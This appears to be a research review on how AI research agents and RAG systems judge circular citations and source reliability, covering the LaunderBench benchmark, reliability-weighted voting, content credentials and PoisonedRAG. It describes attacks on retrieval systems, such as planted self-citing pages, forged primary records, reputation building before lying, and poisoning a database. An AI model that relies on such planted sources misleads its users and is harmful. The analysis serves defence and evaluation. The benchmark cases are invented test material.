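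*LaunderBench* tests whether language models notice circular citations. Its main example is an invented town, Veramoor. Several pages give 1204 as its founding year and cite one another, but the last link leads to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Given the same pages, GPT-4o-mini answered that the date was widely documented, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered that it came from a single anonymous guess.

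Together, these pages are no stronger evidence for the date than the guess, whereas five independent reports would be strong evidence. The town may still date from 1204, but it is a mistake to present the date as established.

### One hundred weak origins

The benchmark has 100 such cases in 20 subject areas, all about invented things, so that no model could know the answers from training. In each case, the model gets five pages and a note showing which pages cite which. The origin is an anonymous guess on a forum, a blogger's hunch, an unsourced wiki edit, an article from a content farm, or labelled fiction that later pages repeated as fact. In about a third of the cases, the pages form a single chain. In another third, the other four pages all cite the origin directly. In the rest, two chains that look separate lead back to the same page.

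Ninety-six of the cases have a matched control in which the same claim rests on at least two primary records that do not cite each other. One claim is that the alloy Karneth bronze melts at 924 °C. In the weak version, four pages state the figure confidently, citing a hobbyist who melted scraps in a garage furnace and admits having no data. In the sound version, the figure comes from a laboratory report and an entry in an alloy registry. The controls are necessary because a model that doubted everything would score perfectly on the weak versions.

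The model is prompted to answer the question and state how well established the answer is. Another model then judges whether the answer presents the claim as established. Its verdicts matched the majority view of five human annotators on all 72 answers in a sample.

Seven of the twelve models presented between 29% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 96% (GPT-4o-mini) of the weak claims as established. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen models fell in between. The remaining five models (GPT-5.5, o3, and Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) presented only 0% to 5% of the weak claims as established, and they accepted 79% to 100% of the sound claims. When the six worst models accepted a weak claim, 79% of their answers explicitly cited agreement among several sources as support.

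The way pages link to one another seems to affect whether a model accepts their claims. GPT-4.1 accepted 33 of 34 weak claims when the pages formed a single chain, 22 of 33 when they formed two chains, and 7 of 33 when every page cited the origin directly. The comparison is rough because the claims also differed between arrangements, but it suggests that planted pages are more likely to mislead a model if they cite one another than if they all cite the same page.

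The percentages depend heavily on which model wrote the cases. GPT-4o-mini accepted 96% of the weak claims in the original 100 cases, which Claude Opus wrote, but 37% and 47% in two further sets of 30, written by o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro respectively. The five best models accepted none of the weak claims in the new sets, so the split between the models that did well and those that did badly is more reliable than any single rate. Most of the models that did badly are old or cheap, but research agents still use cheap models for much of their work.

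### When only the links differ

The text of the weak pages often showed that they were unreliable. For example, the hobbyist calls the melting point a hunch, so a model could reject it from that wording alone, without following any links.

To test whether models use the links, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of cases in which every page has the same neutral tone and the claims originate in dated registry entries. The two cases in each pair differ only in where two of the links point, so the pages trace back to one registry entry in one case and two separate entries in the other. The table shows how often each model presented the claim as established.

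| Model | Weak claims in the main test | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 4% | 93% |
| o3 | 5% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% |
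| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 76% | 69% |

Only GPT-5.5, o3, Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly responded to the links. Gemini, which the researchers tested separately, went from 18% with one origin to 99% with two. Sonnet and Haiku had rejected nearly all the weak claims in the main test, but here they accepted most claims that had a single origin. They therefore rejected the claims in the main test because of the wording of the origin page.

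The researchers confirmed this by rewriting the registry entries as notes in which the writer called the figure a personal guess. No model then accepted more than 4% of the claims, even when two separate guesses agreed. Rejecting guesses is mostly sensible, but two people who independently guess the same figure from hundreds of possibilities probably know something about the true one.

Accepting a claim because of one registry entry is not clearly a mistake, since an official register is usually right about such things. A model that accepts a claim on one entry can also be expected to give the same answer when there are two. The flat results of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore reflect a low standard of proof rather than an inability to follow links, as the researchers acknowledge. But manipulators do not label their made-up claims as guesses, so a model that relies on such labels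 has little protection against manipulation.

### Knowing the origin and using it

Some models can trace a claim when asked, but don't use the result when they answer. When GPT-4o had to classify the sourcing of the 100 weak claims, it marked 97 as weak or circular. When it simply answered the questions, it presented 72 of the same claims as established. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked all 100 as weak or circular, but presented 29 as established in its answers.

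On 30 of the cases, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini different kinds of help:

| Information added to the pages | Weak claims presented as established |
|---|---|
| The full citation graph | 22 of 30 |
| The page or pages where the claim originated | 6 of 30 |
| The model's own written diagnosis of the sourcing | 4 of 30 |
| The type of source, or a verdict on how strongly to state the claim | 0 of 30 |

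A complete map of the citations barely helped the model that most needed help. A separate task shows that such maps can even reduce accuracy. Models read about a rumour passed from person to person and had to identify who saw the event, who heard about it from the witness, and who heard about it less directly. GPT-4o made no mistakes when shuffled sentences described the chain, but with an explicit list of who told whom, its accuracy fell to 25% for chains of six steps. Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 did better with the list.

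Reasoning in general did not help much either. Asking GPT-4o-mini to think step by step before answering lowered its rate in the main test from 96% to 89%. But an instruction to trace the sources was enough for GPT-4.1-mini, so the easiest thing for a developer to try is a prompt that asks specifically about the sources' origins.

### Passing a verdict from one model to another

In many research agents, the model that writes the answer never sees the web pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system in which the writing model works from a plan, one-page notes by other agents, and a numbered list of web addresses. A warning about a weak source can reach the reader only if those notes include it, and each further summary may omit it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied agents that passed on rules they had worked out, and found that most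 of the loss occurred when one agent summarised another's summary.

*LaunderBench* proposes that one capable model judge a claim's origin once and pass on a fixed record with its briefing. The record contains the claimed value, whether it is verified, one of four labels (independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting, or unknown), and the basis for the judgement. The researchers tested this with four models that had done badly on the main test. Each wrote its answers from one of three kinds of notes, without the pages. The figures are out of 100 weak claims.

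| Answering model | Marked as weak when asked directly | Accepted, from its own summary | Accepted, from its summary and its own label | Accepted, with Opus's briefing and record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognised nearly all the weak claims but left the problem out of its summaries. Attaching GPT-4o's own labels almost solved this. GPT-4o-mini gained much less from its own labels because it had mislabelled most of the claims. With Opus's record, the four models together accepted none of the 400 weak claims and all 384 sound ones.

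These perfect scores show that the models follow a label, which is easier than judging a source. A fixed English sentence with the same content worked just as well as structured data, so the format hardly matters. When Opus described the sourcing in its own words, the models still rejected all the weak claims, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 sound ones because its descriptions sometimes added caveats. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, two small models ignored a note that several reports shared one source. The note left the models to draw the conclusion themselves, which may be why it worked less well than a verdict.

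The answering models follow wrong verdicts almost as reliably as correct ones. When the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini judge the origins, it mistook 41 of the 100 weak claims for well-sourced ones. The answering models accepted those claims in 159 of 164 cases, and never accepted a weak claim that GPT-4.1-mini had judged correctly. A manipulator who deceives the judging model will therefore usually deceive the models that rely on its record, but a developer has only one model to test and improve.

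A high score on the labelling test is not enough to choose that model. Nine of the 20 candidates labelled every weak and every sound case correctly, including cheap ones such as Haiku and GPT-5-mini, but most of the weak origins included text that disclosed their weakness. In the stricter test with neutral pages and one origin, Haiku correctly reported both the origin and the number of origins in only 17 of 100 cases. The researchers did not test pages written to deceive, and a good score on pages that are openly guesswork is poor evidence that a model can judge deceptive ones.

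The record also had no label for cases where other pages repeat one good source, which are probably common on the real web. The researchers have since added a field for the number of independent sources. Each record covered a single claim, whereas a research report may contain hundreds of claims.

For a single question, the handoff may not be worth the trouble. When GPT-5-mini answered by itself, it accepted all the sound claims and none of the weak ones, so it could write the answer without a handoff. The handoff makes more sense when many answers reuse the same judgement, or when someone needs to check it later.

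### What an answer's own citations record

An answer's citations can be misleading. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked the citations in research reports written by 14 models. The links mostly worked and led to relevant pages, but the reports scored lowest on factual accuracy, which fell as the models searched more.

A cited page can also support a claim that the model got from somewhere else. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this by changing a fact, usually a date, in all the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that gave the changed fact had used the passages, while one that still gave the original had relied on memory. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. The four larger models still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory.

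These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For one Qwen model, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the date changed by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it changed by 120 to 200 years. A model that answers from memory may have read the passage and rejected its absurd date rather than ignored it. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answers gave both the passage's date and the remembered one, and noted that the source seemed wrong. Memory can thus protect an answer against a planted page, but if the answer still links to that page, the link misleads the reader about where the answer came from.

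Automatic checks of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, when the page and the model's memory agree, but in the experiment the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory, and the checks missed the contradictions. A simple comparison of dates would have caught them.

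Another way to measure how an answer uses its sources is to remove one document at a time and see whether the answer changes. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built a system that does this and sorts documents into four groups by whether the answer cites them and whether removing them changes the answer. They propose keeping a record for each claim that lists the documents retrieved, those cited, each document's group, and how the system measured influence. The system works with whole documents, so it can't yet identify which document produced which claim.

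The evidence for ProvenAI's measure of influence is thin. The researchers ran the system on 7,405 questions but switched off the removal test, which checks whether the answer changes when a document is removed and needs about 11 runs per question. They report its results for only one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The answer cited the two correct documents, but removing any of seven uncited ones also changed it. The influence score averaged 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, meaning that removing a document typically changed almost every word of the answer. This seems to reflect unstable wording more than the influence of those seven documents.

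Influence is also different from support. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do, makes this distinction. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. In the case of Veramoor, a perfect record of influence might show that all five pages shaped the answer, but it would not show that the date on four of them came from the fifth. To show that, the system also has to record where each page's claim came from.

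More detailed records may not change what readers do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an answer into claims, matches them with claims and evidence in scientific papers, and marks the answer's unsupported claims. Twenty-six researchers used both this interface and an ordinary one with citations to edit text written by a language model. They trusted the model less with the detailed interface but relied on its text about as much. They had limited time and found the screen cluttered, so a simpler design might work better. Still, readers may not do the checking if a system leaves all of it to them.

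### Signed records from publishers

Publishers could attach records of origin themselves. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *content credentials* are digitally signed records of a file's origin and edits. If anyone later alters the file or the record, software can detect that the two no longer match.

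A record can also list the earlier works used to make a new one, along with the records of those works. C2PA calls these earlier works ingredients. In principle, this would solve much of the circular citation problem. An article based on an agency story would list that story as an ingredient, and an AI system could follow the records back to the agency instead of guessing the source from the text.

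Most early uses of the C2PA standard involved photographs, but it now also covers text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts the record of origin in invisible characters at the end of the text. Copying a paragraph from the middle therefore omits the record, and someone rewriting the article can leave it out too.

News publishers may also have good reasons to remove earlier records of a work's origin, which can reveal where a photographer was or who supplied the material. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, therefore recommends in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) that publishers remove all existing records and sign the finished work afresh until tools for hiding sensitive details are more widespread. This protects sources, but an AI system can then trace the work only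 as far as the publisher that signed it.

A credential does not show that the content is true, as both organisations state. If the author of the forum post about Veramoor had signed it, the date would still be a guess. If four publishers signed the pages that repeat the date, their signatures would prove only that four publishers had repeated it, but a poorly designed system might treat them as confirmation.

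Signatures would help most when knowing who published a page is enough to answer the question. An airline's signed contact page could show that its phone number is genuine, even if many forum posts give a different one. A fake copy of an online shop could reuse the real shop's text but could not sign its pages as the real shop. In both cases, AI systems would have to check the signature and match it to the right company.

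Manipulators can get signatures too. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers, but it checks only that they publish journalism, not whether that journalism is good or true. A certificate for signing as a publisher costs hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year. Ten false identities would cost thousands, which could deter a small fraudster but not a well-funded state campaign.

It is also unclear how a system should treat pages without credentials. IPTC hopes that missing credentials will eventually signal that content may be untrustworthy. C2PA warns against assuming this, because adding credentials is optional. For now, a system that ignored unsigned text would ignore most of the web.

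### Missing and forged links

Every page in *LaunderBench* shows which pages it cites, but real pages often don't. When they don't, a system has to work out which page copied which from quotations, similar wording and publication dates, and any of these clues can be missing or wrong.

Even when the links exist, a search may not return the origin. An anonymous forum post can easily rank below the polished pages that repeat it. In a pilot with 30 cases, GPT-4o-mini presented 2 weak claims as established when the prompt included the origin page, which contained the only caveat, and 23 when that page was missing. Haiku presented none as established with the page and 5 without it. In the same study, an open-source research agent using a simulated search engine did not retrieve the origin page in any of 120 runs. An agent that follows citations backwards would be more likely to find such pages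 than one that only runs more searches.

A model may find where a claim originated and still not detect that the claim is unsupported. The researchers collected 20 real cases of circular reporting, including the false story that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. For ten of them, they located the unsourced Wikipedia edit in which the claim first appeared. Given only the later pages, GPT-4o-mini presented seven of these ten claims as established. It also accepted seven when the original edit was added, treating the edit as another source that agreed. When a page explaining the error was added instead of the edit, it accepted only one. Opus accepted one claim from the later pages alone and none with either addition, but its training data had sometimes already identified the story as false.

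A manipulator who expects AI systems to trace citations can invent primary records that cite nothing. The primary records in the benchmark's sound cases also cite nothing, because the information begins with them. Someone could invent a parish register, a land survey and a museum catalogue that all date Veramoor to 1204, put them on three websites, and have other pages cite them. To a model that follows links, this would look just like a sound case. The best models accepted 79% to 100% of the sound claims, which also rested on made-up documents that the models had no way to check.

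Sonnet's low score on those cases therefore looks better. When Sonnet and Opus did not accept a sound claim as established, it was mostly because they could not verify the documents outside the prompt. The websites' obvious placeholder addresses made this easy to notice. Sonnet accepted 94 of 96 sound claims when the prompt no longer asked about the strength of the evidence. In one case, Opus treated it as suspicious that three measurement methods had produced exactly the same figure. Such doubts lower a model's benchmark score, but they could expose forged evidence that is too neat.

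False citations are easier to catch than missing ones. If a page cites a university study that never mentions the claim, a system can open the study and check, unless the study is paywalled. False dates are harder to catch. A manipulator could backdate a page so that an honest report seems to have copied it. Dates recorded by someone other than the page's publisher are more reliable. The researchers used Wikipedia's revision histories and archived copies of web pages to establish the order of events in their ten Wikipedia cases.

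None of these checks can confirm the contents of an original document. If the citations lead back to a parish register that appears on only one website, the system has to decide how far to trust whoever runs that website.

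## Weighting sources by their estimated reliability

When a claim traces back to a single website, one way to judge it is by how often that website is right about other things. People can't check every website by hand, so *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park et al., 2024) proposes "reliability-aware RAG" (RA-RAG), a system that scores sources automatically, without anyone supplying the right answers.

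### How RA-RAG scores its sources

Unlike ordinary RAG, RA-RAG keeps each source's documents separate. A source can be a news website, a social media account or a single politician. Before the system answers any users, it scores the sources as follows:

1. It turns claims in the documents into test questions. A document that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks, for example, leads to the question "What causes COVID-19?"
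2. A language model answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents. If they don't support an answer, the system records "I don't know".
3. The system groups answers that mean the same thing and holds a vote, in which every source starts with a weight of 1.
4. Each source's estimated reliability, *w*, is the share of its answers that match the winning ones. Questions on which it had no answer don't count.
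5. Each source gets a new weight, *v* = *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. The system repeats the vote and the scoring until the weights settle.

Models often answer from memory when the documents are irrelevant. Without the check for unsupported answers, the source gets credit or blame for the model's own knowledge. In a test with one good source and four bad ones that had few relevant documents, accuracy was 53.7% with the check and 49.0% without it.

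RA-RAG answers a user's question by checking sources from the most to the least reliable, stopping once four have given an answer. It then chooses the answer whose sources have the highest total weight. One question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and the others had no answer. The two that agreed had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 and a combined weight of 1.48. The third had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG chose its answer, which was correct.

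With 1,000 sources available, stopping at four reduced RA-RAG's model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9 and lowered its accuracy from 78.0% to 76.8%.

### Accuracy as bad sources multiply

Hwang and colleagues took 1,600 questions from each of three standard collections: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They used 200 from each collection to score the sources and the other 1,400 for the test. They built nine artificial sources, each with documents on about 60% of the questions. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, a small model.

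| Bad sources out of nine | Plain RAG | Unweighted vote | RA-RAG | Vote with the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did about as well as a vote that used the true reliabilities. Even that vote got worse as bad sources replaced good ones, partly because fewer good documents were left. With seven bad sources, neither of the two good ones had any documents for 16% of the questions. On TriviaQA with seven bad sources, RA-RAG scored 72.2%, while the unweighted vote scored 47.7%, below the 62.1% the model scored from memory alone.

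The system could pick out two good sources among seven bad ones, without anyone marking the answers, because the bad sources did not coordinate. The researchers wrote nine wrong answers to each question, and a source that lied picked one of them at random. Two bad sources therefore agree only about 10% of the time, while two good ones agree 81% of the time. A good source matches the winning answer more often than a bad one, so it gets more weight in the next round.

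Seven websites run by one person could all give the same wrong answer. They would win the first vote on most questions, earn high scores for matching the winning answer, and lower the scores of the two honest sources. Hwang and colleagues did not test this, so the 55.8% is not evidence that RA-RAG resists organised manipulation.

They also tried the method on real claims by two politicians and by an X account that shares breaking news. The system looked up each claim in Google News and estimated how reliable the politicians and the account were.

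| Source | Estimated reliability | Share of claims that fact-checking found true |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| X account | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, but this task is easier than rating an unknown website. Google had already chosen which outlets to include, and some of them may have published fact-checks of the same claims. Hwang and colleagues say the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare.

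### TruthFinder and Knowledge-Based Trust

Computer scientists call this approach *truth discovery*, and it is older than today's language models. *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007) introduced TruthFinder, an algorithm based on a circular definition: a website is trustworthy if it provides many true facts, and a fact is likely to be true if many trustworthy websites provide it. RA-RAG's voting loop extends an earlier one, introduced in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) to combine the answers of workers who label data.

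*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google researchers, applied the idea to a large part of the web. It estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages, using 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion pages. The method had to separate a page's errors from the far more common errors of the programs that read it. In the paper's example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five programs of uneven quality read these pages and extract "American" twelve times and "Kenyan" twelve times. A system that didn't separate the two kinds of error would count the programs' mistakes against accurate websites. RA-RAG's check for unsupported answers addresses a similar problem with language models.

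Knowledge-Based Trust measures something quite different from PageRank, Google's link-based score. Of the 15 gossip websites the researchers looked up, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The researchers also inspected 100 websites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring accuracy can therefore help small, careful websites that few people link to.

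However, 12 of the 100 websites did not have enough non-trivial facts to pass the inspection. A website about Hindi films, for example, can inflate its score by correctly listing the language of thousands of films as Hindi. This can happen unintentionally, but a manipulator could also do it on purpose.

### How much a good record should count

One rule for yes-or-no questions gives a source that is right with probability *p* the weight ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds of being right. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that this rule is optimal if the sources err independently, both answers are equally likely at the start, and the true reliabilities are known. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) analyse it in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*.

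A source with a reliability of 0.9 gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. A source with a reliability of 0.6 gets ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so three of them total 1.22. If the better source answers yes and the other three answer no, yes wins by 2.20 to 1.22 and has a probability of 0.73. An unweighted vote would have chosen no, three to one. It takes six sources with a reliability of 0.6 to outvote the one with 0.9.

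RA-RAG's formula can give a different result. With four sources (*N* = 4), the better one gets 4 × 0.9 − 1 = 2.6 and the others get 1.4 each, so the three win by 4.2 to 2.6. For a yes-or-no question, the better source should win, and it would, by 0.8 to 0.6, if *N* were set to 2, the number of possible answers. The formula's result is right when a question has many possible answers, because independent sources seldom make the same mistake. With nine equally likely wrong answers, as in the RA-RAG experiment, the three sources' shared answer is about 30 times as likely to be correct as the better source's answer.

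A short record can give a source too much weight. If a source is right five times out of five, its estimated reliability is 1 and its log-odds weight is infinite. A common correction is to add one right and one wrong answer to every record, which lowers this estimate to 6/7, or about 0.86. RA-RAG's formula never gives an infinite weight, but it doesn't adjust for short records, so a source that answers only three of the test questions and matches the vote on all three ranks above one that matches the vote on 190 out of 200.

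### Building a reputation in order to lie

Suppose the source with a reliability of 0.9 is the website of someone who sells a dietary supplement. The website has accurate pages on vitamins, calories and human anatomy, and gets 180 of 200 test questions right. The seller lies only about whether the supplement is safe. Three honest websites, each with a reliability of 0.6, correctly report that it isn't.

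The weighted vote gives the seller's lie a probability of 0.73. The seller would have made this claim whether or not it was true, so it should have no weight. The three honest reports alone would give the truth a probability of 0.77. An unweighted vote would also have got this question right, so the manipulation works here because of the reliability weights.

If the system finds the lie and counts it as one more wrong answer, the seller's record drops to 180 right out of 201, and its weight falls only from 2.20 to 2.15. The record is also easy to build, because anyone can copy correct facts from an encyclopedia. Even with the correction for short records, eight right answers and no wrong ones give an estimate of 0.9.

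Researchers have described this tactic in other systems that score their participants. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* (Tahmasebian et al.) notes that malicious workers may answer some tasks reliably to pass as normal, then give wrong answers to the tasks they care about. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes online sellers who behave honestly in many small sales and cheat in a large one. Their tactic works when the reputation score ignores the value of each sale. RA-RAG similarly gives a question about a capital city the same weight as one about drug safety.

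A manipulator can also raise a source's score with copies. Suppose website A is right on 90% of questions, website B is right on 60%, and website C copies B. If only these three vote, B and C outvote A whenever they disagree with it, so both get an estimated reliability of 100%. A matches the winner only when A and B are both right (assuming that they never make the same mistake), so its estimate is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Repeating the vote with the new weights doesn't help, because B and C now have more weight. Detecting the copy before scoring would solve this, but Dong and colleagues wrote in 2015 that doing so for billions of web sources was still an open problem.

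Manipulators who know how the scoring works can do more damage. Truth discovery treats a source as reliable if it usually agrees with the others. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) calculated which false values would do the most harm to two such methods in crowdsourcing, where the sources are workers. If 10% of the workers were fake, they could increase the errors substantially. One defence the paper tested splits the workers into groups, calculates a weighted average for each group and uses the median of those averages. A few fake workers can then distort their own groups without moving the final result much.

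Updating reliability scores can reduce the influence of a source that becomes generally unreliable, such as a hacked news account, which Hwang and colleagues mention as a risk. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulated suppliers of computer chips who behaved well for 500,000 transactions and then turned malicious. Their reputations eventually fell as low as if they had been malicious from the start. RA-RAG took about 15 hours to score 1,000 sources on one graphics processor, so a company could repeat the scoring every day. But a single lie among hundreds of accurate statements barely affects the score, and the system has to discover the lie before it can lower the score.

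### Fixed scores by type of source

A simpler method is to give each type of source a fixed score, which a manipulator can't raise by answering easy questions. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on 120 health documents. They multiplied each document's similarity to the query by one of these scores:

| Type of source | Score |
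|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed work | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Report by an organisation | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated text | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated text | 0.30 |

The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, so the increase does not show that answers would be more accurate. The increase may reflect the types of document that happened to cover those topics in this small collection.

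The collection also included ten documents with false medical claims, written to match the queries. Across the ten queries, they took 14 of the 50 places in the top five results (28%), down only from 16 (32%). They took fewer places for four queries but more for two. This is a weak result, given that every false document was labelled "user-generated" or "AI-generated" and a user-generated document had to be about 2.4 times as similar to the query as a peer-reviewed one to rank equally. The false documents may have stayed in the top five because the collection had few better documents on the same topic.

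The researchers tried three sets of scores on four of the queries. Ordinary ranking gave 50% relevant results. The scores in the table, which have a range of 0.65, gave 80%, as did a set with a range of 0.89. A set with a range of only 0.25 gave 55%. The exact values therefore seem to matter little as long as they are far enough apart, though four queries with five results each are a very small test. The researchers did not vary which types ranked above others, and people are more likely to disagree about that than about the gaps between scores.

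The method also depends on correct labels. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that false documents were harder to suppress when their labels overstated their reliability. On the web, a system would probably have to infer a source's type from its address, so it would assign a reliability of 0.90 to the forged support numbers on government websites.

### Who should decide which sources to trust

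*Social web and Wikipedia* (2025) points out that no global norms assure the quality of information on the web, so readers rely on trust in particular sources. An AI system that weights sources partly decides for its users which ones to trust. Its developers can choose the reliability scores themselves, buy them from a rating company, ask users, or calculate them from agreement between sources, and each option gives someone influence over what millions of people read.

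One objection to official ratings is that respected institutions can be wrong. In March 2020, the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, a position it later changed. A system that favoured health authorities would have given less weight to the scientists who disagreed. Defenders can reply that several lower-rated sources can still outweigh a higher-rated one. Two independent sources with a reliability of 0.8 have a combined log-odds weight of 2.77, compared with 2.20 for one source with a reliability of 0.9. But this requires the system to retrieve the dissenting sources and give them good scores, and a system that uses a fixed table of ratings may not do either.

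Institutions can also have an interest in the answer. In the table of fixed scores, an announcement by the Russian Defence Ministry about a captured village gets 0.90, the same as a weather report from a public meteorological office. A government can replace an agency's staff or rewrite its pages without changing the web address, so the score stays the same. The unintended preference for government sources that Schuster and colleagues found in language models has the same weakness. Hwang and colleagues object to reputation scores more generally, because reputation doesn't necessarily match reliability and many sources have no known reputation.

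Measuring accuracy avoids some of this, since it doesn't matter who runs a website if its facts are right. But it works badly for sources that yield few facts to check. In the data for Knowledge-Based Trust, 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five facts. A village newspaper may also be the only source on most of what it reports, so a system can't compare its stories with anyone else's.

A fair starting score for new sources is hard to choose. At 0.5, a new website has a log-odds weight of zero and can't affect a vote until it has a record. At 0.8, the starting value in Knowledge-Based Trust, two new websites would outvote an established one with 0.9. A high starting score also helps people who have lost their reputation. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) describes *whitewashing*, in which someone with a bad score rejoins under a new identity.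 On the web, this may require only a new domain name. They could also buy an old website and inherit its good record, unless the system detects the change of owner.

Scoring websites separately on each topic would make a bought or borrowed reputation less useful, because accurate pages about geography would no longer make a website credible on medicine. Dong and colleagues propose something similar, which is to ignore facts unrelated to a website's main topics. But each topic score would rest on less evidence. If a source is right on 180 of 200 questions, its true reliability is probably between 0.85 and 0.94. If those questions are split evenly across 20 topics and the source gets nine out of ten right on one of them, its true reliability on that topic could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to almost 1. Topic scores also wouldn't stop the supplement seller, whose accurate pages were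 about health.

Another approach is to have many people assign the weights, so that no single rater decides. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who sometimes misjudge the experts they rate. A judge who is right 80% of the time rates an expert whose reliability is 0.9 at 0.74, and one whose reliability is 0.6 at 0.56. The better expert's weight falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but still exceeds the combined weight of three of the weaker experts, 0.72. Fallible judges can therefore produce useful weights. But the model assumes that they judge independently, which is not true if a manipulator creates many fake judges.

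Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use user feedback to decide which documents to trust when they disagree. Their system gives similar trust scores to documents that support each other and pushes the scores of two contradictory documents toward adding up to 1. These rules can't determine which of the two deserves the higher score, so user ratings set the scores of some documents near 1 or 0, and the effect spreads to related documents.

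The method improved answers in tests with planted false documents. But for two of the three datasets, the researchers simulated the sources and put the false documents in separate groups from the true ones. A bad rating for one false document then lowers the scores of others like it without affecting true ones. Reddit and Medium don't separate true and false posts this way. The ratings can also be unreliable, because users may approve of a wrong answer that sounds right and manipulators can submit fake ratings.

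Showing the reasons for a reliability score would make mistakes easier to find, whoever assigns the score. Instead of showing only a score of 0.9, a system could show that a website was right on 180 of 200 questions, that only six of the questions were about drug safety, and that the website's owner sells the product in question. The owner could then dispute particular errors, and a reader checking a claim about drug safety could see that the website's good record is mostly on other subjects. The risk is that a manipulator who knows the test questions can prepare accurate pages for just those questions. Examination boards have the same problem, so they keep questions secret until the exam is over and write new ones for the next.

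## Voting rules with proofs, and coordinated fakes that test them

A manipulator can build a good record for a source before using it to lie. Some defences therefore ignore past records and limit how much a few documents can change an answer, whatever those documents contain. Several come with mathematical proofs, but the proofs generally require the system to retrieve more honest documents than planted ones.

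### Five texts among 2.7 million

Much of this work responds to an attack described in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers chose a set of questions and a false answer to each, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?". They then added five texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 others. The system gave the false answer to 97% of the questions, although the simulated attacker could not read the database or query the retriever or the model.

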